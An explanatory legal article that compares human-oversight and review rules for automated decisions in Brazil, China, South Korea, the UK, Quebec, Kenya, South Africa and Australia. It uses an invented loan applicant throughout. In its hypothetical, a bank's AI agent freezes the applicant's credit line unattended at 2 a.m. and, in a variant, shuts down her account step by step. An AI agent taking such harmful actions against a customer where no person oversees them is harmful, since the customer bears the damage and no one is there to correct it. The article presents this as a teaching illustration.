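# Human oversight requirements for automated decisions outside the EU and the United States

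## What a human oversight requirement is

A human oversight requirement is a rule that gives people a part in decisions that software would otherwise make alone. Banks use software to grant and refuse loans, employers use it to sort job applications, and welfare offices use it to set or stop benefits. Many countries now require, or at least assume, that a person can review such a decision and change it. These countries differ on when that person must act and who can insist on it.

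An *automated decision* is a decision about a person that software makes or largely determines. It is *solely automated* if no person takes a meaningful part in it. A *consequential decision* has a legal or similarly serious effect on someone, such as a refusal of credit, though the exact test varies by law. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses an AI system to make or support decisions, and the *provider* is the organisation that develops the system or supplies it to others. Official definitions can be much looser. According to *The Legal Systems Selected for Comparison*, two French state bodies define an automated administrative decision as a series of computer operations on several pieces of data, aimed at a result, which would include a payroll calculation.

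People can be involved in an automated decision at three points. With approval, the software recommends and a person decides before anything takes effect. *Human oversight* in the narrow sense means that people supervise the system while it runs and can override or stop it. *Human review* means that a person re-examines one decision afterwards and can change it. The phrase "human oversight requirement" covers all three, although they work differently. An approver sees every file, often in a hurry, while a supervisor sees totals and alarms and may never open a file. A reviewer studies one case closely after the decision has taken effect, usually because somebody complained.

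A reviewer also needs the power to change the result. *Approaches adopted to the "right to contest" AI decisions* (Svetlichnaya, 2025) describes a 2021 opinion on credit decisions from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the watchdog for the EU's own institutions. The opinion called for a reviewer with appropriate authority and the capability to alter the outcome, who looks at all the relevant data, including anything the applicant adds. Svetlichnaya notes that it gave no criteria for the authority or the capability.

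### The loan example

Nadia Ferro, an invented applicant, is a self-employed caterer. In March she asks her bank for a loan of 12,000 in local currency to replace her van. The bank (the deployer) uses a scoring model it bought from a software company (the provider). The model scores applicants from 0 to 1,000, and the bank lends to those who score 620 or above. Nadia scores 584. The score is wrong because the model used only one of her two business accounts and missed about a third of her income. With both accounts included, she would have scored 641 and received the loan.

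The file goes to a clerk, whose screen shows the score, the cut-off and the word "decline". The clerk may overrule the model but must justify each override in writing, and has 300 files to clear that day. The clerk clicks "confirm" after six seconds without opening the bank statements. Nadia receives a letter that gives "credit assessment" as the reason and does not mention software.

Three weeks later, the bank uses an *AI agent*, a system that plans and takes actions such as payments or bookings with little step-by-step instruction, on Nadia's account. The agent's job is to limit losses on existing customers. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, it retrieves the loan refusal, combines it with a late phone bill, and freezes Nadia's existing credit line of 3,000. The bank set a *confirmation step*, a point at which the agent must stop until a person approves its next action, only for credit lines above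 5,000. A risk team can pause the agent from a dashboard of daily totals, but nobody on the team works weekends. By Saturday afternoon, a payment to one of Nadia's suppliers has bounced.

There are two decisions here, and the error in the first carried over into the second. The refusal had an approver, at least on paper, but the only human oversight of the freeze was a pause button that nobody was there to press. No human has reviewed either decision, and none will unless Nadia asks or a rule requires the bank to do it.

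### Why a human at all

One reason to require human oversight is to catch errors. Anyone who had opened Nadia's statements would have seen the second account. But her case is easy because she knows she lost something. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) gives the hypothetical example of a bank whose automated loan service offers a customer a loan but ignores facts about the customer's life that would have justified a larger loan on better terms. The customer leaves content, so a safeguard that depends on a complaint will never catch the error.

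The other reason is respect for a person's claim not to be judged by a machine alone, which would apply even if Nadia's 584 were correct. On this view, the bank owes her a hearing from someone who can understand her explanation and answer for the result. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, made a similar argument in 1990. It wanted to protect people's interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, and it warned of institutions that decide solely on the basis of someone's "data shadow". Bygrave reads a concern for dignity into this and suggests that a machine's judgment may sometimes be an injury in itself. Celeste and De Gregorio, in *Digital Humanism*, find the same idea in current EU law, that the human being should outrank machines and, in the end, economic efficiency. Their epigraph, from a German constitutional text, puts the human being above technology and machine.

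The two reasons can support different measures. A second program might catch the missing account more reliably than a tired clerk, but greater accuracy would not satisfy a person's claim to be heard. It is also disputed whether human review delivers either benefit. As early as 1992, the Commission warned that a computer's result has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character" and that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight. This tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny is usually called *automation bias*, and the clerk's six seconds look much like an example of it.

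### From a French ban to Article 22

The legal idea comes from France, where a news report in the 1970s revealed a government plan, called SAFARI, to link the state's records on every citizen through a single identifier. The scandal led to a data protection law in 1978. *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) traces how the rule on automated decisions expanded as it passed through parliament. The government's 1976 bill barred courts and public administration from basing decisions that assessed human conduct on automated processing alone. The final law extended the ban to private decisions and dropped the word "sole" for courts. An automated profile could not be the sole basis for an administrative or private decision, but it could not be a basis for a court ruling at all, which ruled out even software that only advised the judge.

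The lawmakers adopted the rule because they had looked at "crime coefficients" in the United States and feared that decisions would lose their humane character. They conceded that human decisions can be fallible too, but they also worried about a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", a phrase Djeffal quotes from the parliamentary report. Few other laws included such a rule at first. Germany's early data protection laws did not, and neither did Convention 108, the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty.

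The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 extended the idea to every member state in a weaker form. The Commission's 1990 draft, like the French law, had no exceptions. The European Parliament then proposed an exception for consent, which did not survive, and a right to challenge the information behind a harmful result. The final Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that evaluated "certain personal aspects", such as creditworthiness, and had legal or otherwise significant effects. Software could still decide alone where a law allowed it and laid down safeguards. It could also do so in making or carrying out a contract, if the person got the contract they had asked for or had a safeguard such as a chance to put their point of view. A lender relying on the contract exception therefore owed some kind of safeguard to a refused applicant like Nadia, but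 not to an approved one.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 and has applied since May 2018, replaced the directive. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects. Covington's *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025) lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has given explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 22 also restricts the use of especially sensitive data. Lawyers have disagreed about whether the article creates a right that people must invoke or a prohibition that applies automatically. European data protection authorities interpreted it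 as a prohibition in their 2018 guidelines. Under that interpretation, a lender that doesn't qualify for an exception breaks the law with its first automated refusal, whereas if people must invoke the right, the lender can continue until somebody objects.

Article 22 remains in force, although the Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025. A negotiating text described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) kept the prohibition with limited exemptions. In October 2026, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments had agreed their position but the European Parliament had not. The EU's AI Act also contains human oversight duties for "high-risk" systems, but an amendment now in force postpones many of the obligations for these systems to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update*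 (2026). In the United States, the closest equivalents are state rules. California's regulations take effect on 1 January 2027 and will require covered businesses to offer either an opt-out from automated decisions or a human appeal afterwards, with some exceptions (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). Under the regulations, a human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it alongside other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. Colorado's law takes effect the same day, but its implementing rules were still an interim draft in October 2026. That month, Crenshaw listed "meaningful human review" among the obligations with the highest impact in a letter for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026).

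Countries outside the EU borrowed from different stages of this history. In 2020, Djeffal compared non-EU members of Convention 108. Argentina, Morocco and Senegal had followed the original French ban. Albania, Armenia and Monaco had provisions close to the 1995 directive, and Mauritius had matched its rule to Article 22. Mexico and Tunisia had no rule. Uruguay had departed furthest from the European text. Its wording appeared to cover software that only supports a decision, and it required organisations to disclose the criteria behind an assessment. France has since moved away from its original ban, because the GDPR allows national legislators to authorise automated decisions that French law used to forbid (Lanna 2026, *France*).

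### Right, duty or guidance

A requirement can take the form of a right that the affected person invokes, such as Brazil's right to ask for a review or China's *right to refuse* a decision made by automated means alone. Such a right puts the person in control, but it has no effect until they use it. Bygrave observed that a country could satisfy the 1995 directive by giving people the opportunity to object, and that automated decisions could then continue wherever nobody did. Even a successful objection obliged the organisation only to re-examine its criteria critically. Djeffal adds that companies face a much lower risk of legal action when enforcement depends on individuals, which may tempt some of them to break the rule.

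A duty owed to a regulator applies even if nobody complains. The institution must arrange approval, oversight or review and keep evidence of it, because an authority may inspect. India relies mainly on duties of this kind. They can cover cases like the contented customer in Bygrave's example, whose loss shows up only when someone checks many files together. The person affected may not benefit directly, since a regulator can penalise a bank without reopening any particular loan.

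*Guidance* is an official text that recommends conduct and carries no penalty of its own. Singapore and Australia both use a good deal of it. Australia's Voluntary AI Safety Standard of 2024 contains ten "guardrails", including testing and accountability. IAPP's *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker* finds that governments often begin with a strategy or an ethics policy before they legislate. Guidance can be more demanding than law, perhaps because governments find it easier to agree to. A 2020 Council of Europe recommendation goes further than Article 22, which a court can enforce. It says that people should have affordable access to a thorough review and a non-automated decision, and that nobody can waive this right.

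The form of the requirement matters to Nadia as much as its wording. If she has a right, she must first discover that software was involved, which the bank did not disclose in its letter, and then write to the bank. If the bank has a duty, a supervisor can ask how long its clerks spend on each file without ever hearing from her, and can fine the bank even if her credit line stays frozen. If there is only guidance, the bank might have set its confirmation step at 1,000 instead of 5,000 because a regulator recommended it, but it did not, and she cannot use the guidance alone to force the change.

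## Which decisions are covered

Nadia can use a safeguard only if the law covers the decision she wants to challenge. That usually depends on how much of the decision software made and how much the decision matters to her. Eight jurisdictions word these two tests as follows.

| Provision | Status, December 2026 | How automated | How serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, LGPD Article 20 | In force | taken "solely on the basis of automated processing" | "affecting his/her interests" |
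| China, PIPL Article 24 (right to refuse) | In force | made "solely through automated decision-making methods" | "a major influence on the rights and interests of the individual" |
| South Korea, PIPA Article 37-2 (right to object) | In force | made with a "completely automated system" | "a significant effect on his or her right or duty" |
| United Kingdom, UK GDPR Article 22A | In force | "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision" | a legal effect or a "similarly significant effect" |
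| Quebec, private-sector privacy act, section 12.1 | In force | "based exclusively on automated processing" | no test |
| Kenya, Data Protection Act, section 35 | In force | "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" | legal effects, or "significantly affects" the person |
| South Africa, POPIA section 71 | In force | based solely on automated processing "intended to provide a profile" | legal consequences, or an effect "to a substantial degree" |
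| Australia, Australian Privacy Principle 1.7 | Starts 10 December 2026 | a program makes the decision, or does a thing "substantially and directly related" to making it | could be expected to "significantly affect the rights or interests" of a person |

Creemers and Webster (2021) translated the Chinese text, *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*. The Brazilian and Korean wording comes from LGPD Brazil's *Right to Review Decisions Based on Automated Processing of Personal Data* and Prighter's *Rights of Data Subjects for Automated Decision*. The British article is in the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which the UK Parliament amended in 2025. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the change took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions.

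### How automated the decision must be

Seven of the eight provisions have some "solely automated" limit, but only the British one explains it. Anyone applying the British test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person. Ministers can also decide by regulation, with Parliament's approval, whether particular kinds of case count as solely automated.

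China's Article 24 sets two thresholds. A person can demand an explanation whenever automated decision-making produces a decision with a major influence on them, but can refuse only decisions made *solely* that way. Article 73 defines automated decision-making as using a computer program to automatically analyse or assess someone's habits, interests, finances, health or credit, and to make a decision. Wang's chapter on China in *The Legal Systems Selected for Comparison* mistakenly describes the term as undefined. The statute doesn't specify how much human participation removes the right to refuse, so a bank could argue that one click by a clerk is enough, and an applicant could argue that the click adds nothing.

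South Korea's "completely automated system" test may be close to the British one in practice, although its wording looks the strictest. Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms, describes it as covering final decisions made without "any substantive human intervention". The Korean article excludes automatic decisions by administrative authorities. The right to object also does not apply where the organisation relies on certain legal grounds, which include consent and contract in the translation published by USTR, the US trade office. Most loans involve one or the other, so this exception could remove the right to object from much of lending. However, Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making* explains that a similar article in the Credit Information Act takes precedence when companies evaluate people's credit by computer without involving employees.

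Australia has no such limit. Its rule covers programs whose role is "substantially and directly related" to a decision, a two-part test that summaries sometimes reduce to "substantially contribute". OAIC's *Chapter 1 APP 1 Open and transparent management of personal information*, the national privacy regulator's guidance, defines "substantially" as being a key factor in facilitating the human's decision and "directly" as having a direct connection with making it. OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026) gives examples using spreadsheets. A formula that scores callers to a domestic violence crisis line, and so largely determines whom staff answer first, meets both parts of the test. A formula that converts a date of birth into an age may be directly related to a decision, but not substantially.

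### How serious the effect must be

Quebec has no seriousness test, so its rules cover even trivial decisions if software alone made them. Brazil's threshold is nearly as low. The others cover only more serious decisions, and a refusal of credit is close to the standard example. The preamble to the GDPR mentions the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and the OAIC lists "essential banking and credit services" among the interests that would generally qualify.

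South Korea may be an exception, because its article refers to a person's "right or duty" and leaves out interests. Nadia had no right to a new loan, so on a literal reading the refusal might not meet the test, while the freeze would, because it cut off credit she already had under a contract. A Korean court could well read the phrase more broadly.

The same decision can also be serious for one person and trivial for another. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, addressed this in a March 2026 draft, using the example of a frozen bank account. The ICO encouraged organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they can confidently tell which people the decision will seriously affect. Nadia's bank could not have told this at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, because it didn't know she had a supplier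 to pay.

Australia counts beneficial effects as well as harmful ones. It would therefore reach even Bygrave's contented customer.

### A clerk who confirms every score

The refusal Nadia received would very probably still count as solely automated under the British rules, even though her clerk had the power to overrule the model. The British wording makes it hard to read "solely" so literally that any human involvement removes the safeguard. According to a summary of the ICO's draft by the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the human must have real authority, understand the basis of the output and be able to challenge or override it. The clerk had some authority on paper but saw nothing that explained the score.

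European practice supports this. Perkin's *One Year on from Schufa and MEITY* quotes Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who wanted the human to have "expertise and enough time to question the machine-made initial decision". Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's councils, lists relevant controls from an Austrian court ruling. These include training staff to assess cases independently, routinely scrutinising results, keeping records and discussing outcomes with the person concerned, almost none of which Nadia's bank did.

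Courts in Brazil, Kenya, South Africa and Quebec would have to choose between the literal reading and something like the British one, because the words "solely" and "exclusively" fit both. The question would rarely arise under the Australian rule, which can cover a decision even when a person makes it. One of the OAIC's examples is a bank loan officer who relies heavily on a risk score and almost always follows it.

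The British approach has its own drawback, which is that coverage now depends on what happens inside the organisation, perhaps file by file. If another clerk had spent ten minutes on Nadia's statements and still refused her, the decision would have fallen outside the rule, but she would have received the same letter and couldn't have told the difference. Organisations also apply the idea unevenly, and the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence of "inconsistent implementation of meaningful human involvement".

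### A score from one firm that another firm follows

Suppose Nadia's score had come from a credit agency instead of the bank's own model. The agency could argue that it never refused anyone a loan, and the bank could argue that its clerk made the decision. The clearest treatment of this problem is the Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit agency involved.

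A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose her data and delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions. The regulator in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU court whether producing the score was already an automated decision under Article 22.

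The Court of Justice read "decision" in Article 22 broadly enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA's scoring was plainly automated profiling. To assess the score's effect, the Court of Justice relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". It concluded that where a score plays a "determining role" in granting credit, the agency that produces it has made a decision covered by Article 22.

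The court worried that if only the lender's act counted as the decision, OQ could not get an explanation from anyone. The agency would not owe her one because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give her one because it generally doesn't know how the score was produced. The judges also settled an old argument by describing Article 22 as a prohibition in principle that nobody has to invoke individually. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless an exception applied. The South African law firm Michalsons notes that the case went back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provided one.

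The ruling's main strength is that it makes the lender's clerk irrelevant to the agency's position, since no human touches the score at the agency. However, the result depends on how other firms behave, which is a weakness. According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law site, it is less clear that a SCHUFA score was a decision at all, and the court relied on Wiesbaden's description of what lenders do. If lenders followed low scores in, say, 60% of cases, it is hard to know whether the score would still count as a decision. The reasoning about a gap also assumes that separate firms produce and use the score, so it helps Nadia less in the original example, where the bank ran the model itself and the outcome again depends on the clerk.

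Courts outside the EU don't have to follow SCHUFA, and not all of their statutes would lead them to the same result. Brazil's wording supports that result most easily, because Article 20 expressly includes decisions "aimed at defining" a person's credit profile. A score therefore looks like a covered decision whatever the lender does with it. Kenya's section 35 is close to the GDPR's Article 22, and a Kenyan court could adopt SCHUFA's reasoning in full. A British court could also do so, although the ruling came after Brexit and doesn't bind it. The ICO's draft gives "decision" a broad meaning, according to Wiggin's *Automated decision-making*, and the statute highlights profiling.

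South Africa's section 71 is less likely to cover the credit agency. It concerns a decision based on processing that is intended to provide a profile, including a profile of creditworthiness, so it seems to treat the profile and the decision as separate. The section would then cover the lender but not the agency, provided the involvement of the lender's clerk doesn't stop the decision from counting as automated. China's definition has a similar structure because it requires both an assessment and a decision. In Quebec, the agency would also have to "render a decision", though nobody would need to prove a serious effect.

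In South Korea, a credit agency's score is hard to describe as a final decision, but the Credit Information Act may still cover it because that law concerns the evaluation of credit. In Australia, the score need not be a final decision, as the test is whether it was a key factor in the bank's decision. But the duty generally falls on the organisation that arranged for the program to be used. OAIC gives the example of a company that develops and hosts approval software without using it itself, which may only be operating the program. Australian law would therefore probably cover the bank but not the firm that knows how the score works, which is half of the gap that concerned the EU court.

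### A filter that decides which files a human sees

An employer receives 1,000 applications, software ranks them, and a manager carefully reads the top 50. The manager decides on those 50, but the software alone decides on the other 950. The employer may still believe that a human makes its hiring decisions, because the manager does review some applications carefully.

The "solely automated" tests work fairly well for hiring if they are applied to each applicant separately rather than to the whole process. Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* calls screening and ranking tools a textbook example of automated decision-making under British law. Employers often miss this. The ICO spoke with 30 of them between March 2025 and January 2026, and Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes its conclusion that many employers who automate recruitment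 are "likely relying on solely automated decisions".

A filter that selects people *for* human attention is harder to classify. For example, a welfare office might use software to pick claims for investigation. An investigator meets each selected claimant and decides the outcome, so only the selection is automated. Whether the selection is covered depends on the seriousness test. If the office stops payments during the investigation, the selection alone can leave someone without rent money and should be covered in most of the eight jurisdictions. If it just means another form to fill in, it is probably covered only where the threshold is very low, as in Brazil or Quebec.

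### A chain of small actions by an agent

Suppose the bank's agent, instead of freezing Nadia's credit line, cuts the limit from 3,000 to 2,000. A week later it declines to renew her card. Then it switches off her overdraft, and at the end of the month it closes the account for inactivity. The account is inactive because she has no way left to use it. Each step follows from the one before, and no step before the last looks very serious.

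All eight provisions are about "a decision", and someone has to choose what counts as one. The first three steps may fail the seriousness test in the UK or Kenya if each is judged separately, but the steps pass easily if they form one decision to end the relationship. The broader reading has support in SCHUFA, where the Court of Justice accepted that a decision can include "a number of acts which may affect the data subject in many ways". However, the court was discussing different kinds of act, and the case did not involve a sequence. Australia's text helps to cover the card, because refusing or failing to do something counts as doing it, but the early cut in the limit might still lack a direct connection with the closure.

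Human approval of one step in a chain of decisions makes it even harder to tell whether the outcome is covered. If a clerk had properly reviewed the overdraft and agreed to switch it off, the bank might argue that the account closure was no longer solely automated. That argument should fail in Britain, because the human involvement must be in the decision at issue and the clerk never considered closing the account. It has a better chance in South Korea, where the law refers to a "completely automated system", a phrase that describes the machinery more than the decision.

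Even on the generous reading, Nadia may have no serious effect to point to until the account closes. The low thresholds in Brazil and Quebec have an advantage here because they can cover the first cut, while it is still simple to reverse.

### Does "solely" invite a nominal human?

The usual objection to limiting a rule to "solely automated" decisions is that a firm can avoid the rule by adding a person. According to Shoosmiths, the old British rule gave organisations a reason to design significant human involvement into their systems, because it generally prohibited solely automated decisions. That is a good result if the involvement is real. But a clerk who spends six seconds on a file costs less and, on a literal reading, also exempts the decision. The applicant then loses the safeguard without getting a meaningful human review.

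Requiring *meaningful* human involvement formally stops firms from using a token clerk to avoid the rules on solely automated decisions. But the firm still makes the first judgment about whether its own clerks' involvement is meaningful, and an applicant who never learns how the firm works can't dispute that judgment. Another response is to make the exemption less valuable. The UK has now dropped its general prohibition on solely automated decisions, except for especially sensitive data and a few other cases. This probably weakens the incentive to use a token clerk, though Shoosmiths expected it to remove the incentive. The remaining safeguards, including the right to contest a decision, still apply only to solely automated decisions, so a firm that wants to avoid challenges still benefits from a token clerk.

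The more direct solution is to drop "solely", as Australia has done. Its rule depends on what the program contributed to the decision and how much was at stake, which weakens the common objection that a wider test would cover almost every office decision because almost all involve software. OAIC's guidance defines programs broadly enough to include commonly used software, even word processors, but typing up a refusal in a word processor doesn't trigger the rule because the program did nothing to facilitate the decision. The Governance Institute of Australia (2026) wanted to limit the rule to programs that "think, act or learn autonomously". That wording would have created a gap, because a fixed scorecard with ten weights and a cut-off of 620 doesn't think or learn in any ordinary sense but could still have led to Nadia's refusal.

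A wide test still has two difficulties. The first is that "key factor" is a matter of degree, and OAIC reads it broadly. In one of its examples, a scholarship panel may ignore a program's ranking altogether, but the ranking still counts as a key factor because the panel considers it. The second is the work a wide test could create. Australia's test triggers only a light duty to describe the programs in a privacy policy. If the same test gave everyone a right to human review, a lender would have to be ready to re-examine nearly every refusal it makes. A legislature could avoid some of that work by using a wide test for information and a narrower one for stronger rights, which is roughly how China's Article 24 separates the right to an explanation from the right to refuse a decision.

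## Brazil's right to ask for a review, with no promise of a human reviewer

Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD, lets people ask for a review of a solely automated decision, but it does not require a human to carry out the review. The version Congress passed in 2018 did require a human reviewer. The government removed that requirement later that year, and in 2019 the president vetoed an attempt to restore it.

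### What a person can ask for

Under Article 20, a person can ask the *controller*, the organisation that decides how to use their data, to review a solely automated decision that affects their interests. In the loan example, the controller is the bank. If asked, the bank must also give clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures behind the decision, but it can withhold commercial and industrial secrets. If it withholds information for this reason, Brazil's data protection agency, the ANPD, may audit the processing for discrimination, according to LGPD Brazil's English translation.

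The audit power is fairly narrow, because the ANPD doesn't have to use it and the paragraph mentions only discrimination. Nadia's bank overlooked one of her accounts, which may have nothing to do with her race, sex or age, so an audit could find no discrimination and leave her score wrong. An audit is more useful for finding a model that gives a whole neighbourhood lower scores, because no applicant could discover that from a single file. The secrecy exception is also limited. A bank could plausibly call the weights in its model a trade secret, as SCHUFA did in Germany, but it is hard to see how the list of accounts it looked at would be one.

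Almada and Maranhão (2023), in *Contribuições e limites da Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados*, distinguish the right to review from the LGPD's separate right to correct personal data. Correction protects the accuracy of stored information, while review concerns the process that led to a decision. One of their examples is software that screens CVs. Rejecting a candidate is an action, so it can't be true or false in the way that a date of birth can. A candidate whose file is accurate has nothing to correct, but the rejection may still be unfair or unlawful, and a review can reverse it. They add that a flawed model or a software fault can produce a bad decision from perfect data.

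Article 20 also differs from Article 22 of the GDPR, which the EU's Court of Justice treats as a prohibition with exceptions. Almada and Maranhão argue that a right to ask for a review presupposes that organisations may automate decisions, provided they have a legal ground for using the data. In their view, this gives organisations a right to automate, which is stronger than the absence of a ban. A Brazilian bank therefore needs no special exception before its software refuses a loan, and the controls in Article 20 apply only after the decision.

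### How the human reviewer disappeared

The text that Congress approved in 2018 required a "natural person", meaning a human being rather than a company, to carry out the review. Later that year the government issued Provisional Measure 869, an executive act that has the force of law immediately but lapses unless Congress converts it into an ordinary statute. As Almada and Maranhão recount, the measure removed the requirement for a human reviewer but kept the right to a review.

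When Congress converted the measure into law in 2019, it tried to restore the requirement by adding a third paragraph to Article 20, under which a natural person would carry out the review on terms that the ANPD would set. President Jair Bolsonaro signed the bill in July but vetoed that paragraph. His message to the Senate, Presidência da República's *Mensagem nº 288, de 8 de julho de 2019* (2019), lists the economy and science ministries, the Comptroller-General's office and the Central Bank as supporters of the veto.

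The government objected that compulsory human review would make many companies' business models unviable, according to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2019). Almada and Maranhão give financial institutions as an example. The objection has some force because Article 20 covers so many decisions, but the cost depends on how many people ask for a review, and most probably won't. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 applications a day, and one refused applicant in a hundred asks for a review that takes a person 20 minutes. The reviews would take about 33 hours of staff time a day, or four to five full-time reviewers, which a lender of that size could probably afford. A start-up with three employees might struggle with far fewer requests, but the ANPD could perhaps have set lighter requirements for small firms.

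A coalition of civil society groups asked Congress to overturn the veto. According to Congresso em Foco's *Propostas sobre proteção de dados pessoais são debatidas no Congresso*, the coalition argued that automated decisions affect access to credit and jobs, and that they can go wrong through faulty analysis of data or flaws in a system's architecture. Flaws in architecture are the better argument for an outside reviewer, since a system with a design flaw is likely to repeat its mistake when it runs again.

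On 28 August 2019, Congress set the paragraph aside for a separate vote, according to the official record, Congresso Nacional's *Veto Parcial nº 24, de 2019* (2019). Overriding a veto takes the votes of at least 257 deputies and 41 senators, according to *Congresso aprecia vetos presidenciais à Lei nº 13.853/2019*, a bulletin from Serpro, Brazil's state data-processing company. Congress planned to vote on 25 September but did not reach the item that day and voted on 2 October. Almada and Maranhão report that both houses favoured restoring the human reviewer but fell short of the required absolute majority. The veto therefore stood. A second Serpro bulletin, *Congresso aprecia veto ao artigo 20 da LGPD*, concluded that another machine could now carry out the review.

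### Whether a second program is enough

Serpro's reading of Article 20 is the plainer one, since the article requires a review without specifying who or what performs it. The political process removed the requirement for a human reviewer twice, so a court that read it back into the article would arguably be undoing the veto. Almada and Maranhão conclude from this history that lawmakers ultimately rejected a right to *human* review.

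The opposite reading, that the review must involve a person, relies on Article 6 of the LGPD, which requires good faith in all use of personal data and adds principles such as data quality, prevention of harm and non-discrimination. If a bank answers each request by running the same model on the same data, it will normally get the same result, and a review that only repeats the first decision is hard to reconcile with good faith. Some applicants will also raise facts that the model cannot take into account, and on this view only a person can consider them.

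This argument shows fairly convincingly that a review must be able to change the result, but not that a human must always conduct it, since a second program could also retrieve missing bank records. Almada and Maranhão see a review as a check that every stage leading to the decision was adequate, and they accept that a human reviewer might reach the same conclusion as the software. On their account, simply rerunning the software would not be enough, but an automated re-examination of those stages might be.

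The 2019 veto is also compatible with some compulsory human review. It removed a rule requiring human review for every request, but it did not forbid such review or settle what good faith requires in a particular case. A court could order a bank to have a person consider an applicant's new evidence without reinstating the vetoed paragraph, but a general rule requiring a person in every review would be much harder to justify.

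Some Brazilian professional rules require a human decision-maker. In February 2026, the Federal Council of Medicine adopted a resolution, effective 26 August, that treats AI strictly as a support tool and leaves final authority over diagnoses and treatments with the physician. The resolution also bars AI systems from communicating diagnoses directly to patients, according to TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026). A patient therefore gets a human decision-maker from the start, whereas Article 20 does not clearly give a loan applicant one even on request.

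### The ANPD's unfinished work

The ANPD could resolve some of this uncertainty, but it has not yet regulated the right to review. It asked the public about AI and automated decisions in 2024 and published a summary, Technical Note 12/2025, in May 2025. The note draws on 124 contributions from companies, civil society organisations, academics and public institutions, according to Furtado's *Insights from the ANPD's new technical note on automated decisions*. Contributors were particularly worried about credit, employment and digital profiling. They wanted human review to be meaningful where it is required, and several thought a person must be able to understand the logic of a decision and reverse it if necessary.

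These were mostly respondents' opinions, and the note did not make them binding. Agreement that human review should be meaningful *where it is required* also does not settle the main dispute, because the two readings of Article 20 differ on when the law requires it.

In Technical Note 20/2026, ANPD (2026) proposed a regulatory agenda for 2027 and 2028 that includes guidelines on how people can exercise the right to review, covering transparency, explainability and human review. The agency's staff observed that people rarely have the technical knowledge to understand or contest how organisations process their data, and that even a model's developers may not know why it produced a particular result. They also noted that courts, including higher courts, had already issued relevant rulings, for example in cases about transport apps. They recommended 45 days of public consultation on the draft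 agenda, so the guidelines are probably some way off.

Two other ANPD projects relevant to Nadia are also unfinished. The first is a broader regulation on people's data rights, meant to set procedures and deadlines, which the agency proposed carrying over into its new agenda. The second covers the use of personal data for "credit protection", a legal ground that matters to lenders and credit agencies. It was the only one of the 19 projects on the 2025–2026 agenda that the agency had not started, and the agency now plans for it to cover data quality and profiling as well.

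It is uncertain how far the ANPD's guidelines could go. The vetoed paragraph would have given the agency an explicit role in setting the terms of human review. Without it, if the agency required a human reviewer in every case, a company could argue that it had exceeded its powers. The agency could more easily defend guidelines that define an adequate review and identify when software alone can't provide one.

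### Two bills that would add a person

The Senate passed Bill 2338/2023, a general law on AI, on 10 December 2024. That version would give people affected by a high-risk AI system a right to contest its decisions and to obtain human review, taking into account the context, the risk and the state of the technology. It also provides for human oversight of high-risk systems, to prevent or reduce risks to people's rights. Article 20 has neither provision. However, the qualification could weaken the right to human review, because a company might argue that nobody can usefully review the output of a very complex model. A loan applicant would benefit only if the lender's system counted as high-risk.

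The Chamber of Deputies, which must also approve the bill, has repeatedly postponed it. The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, and the deputy responsible for the text agreed to schedule the final opinion for 19 May 2026 and the vote for 27 May. TozziniFreire attributes the delay to political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive provisions and the election calendar. In June, Motta said the Chamber was still preparing its text and needed to talk to the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). By mid-July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

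On 1 October the bill was still before the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). The Chamber returned to technology legislation after the elections, and on 24 November it postponed a vote on a separate bill about digital markets (Altoé, *Câmara adia novamente votação do projeto de lei de mercados digitais*, 2026). The AI bill appears to have remained pending at the start of December 2026. Even if the Chamber approves it, the clauses on human review may differ from the Senate's.

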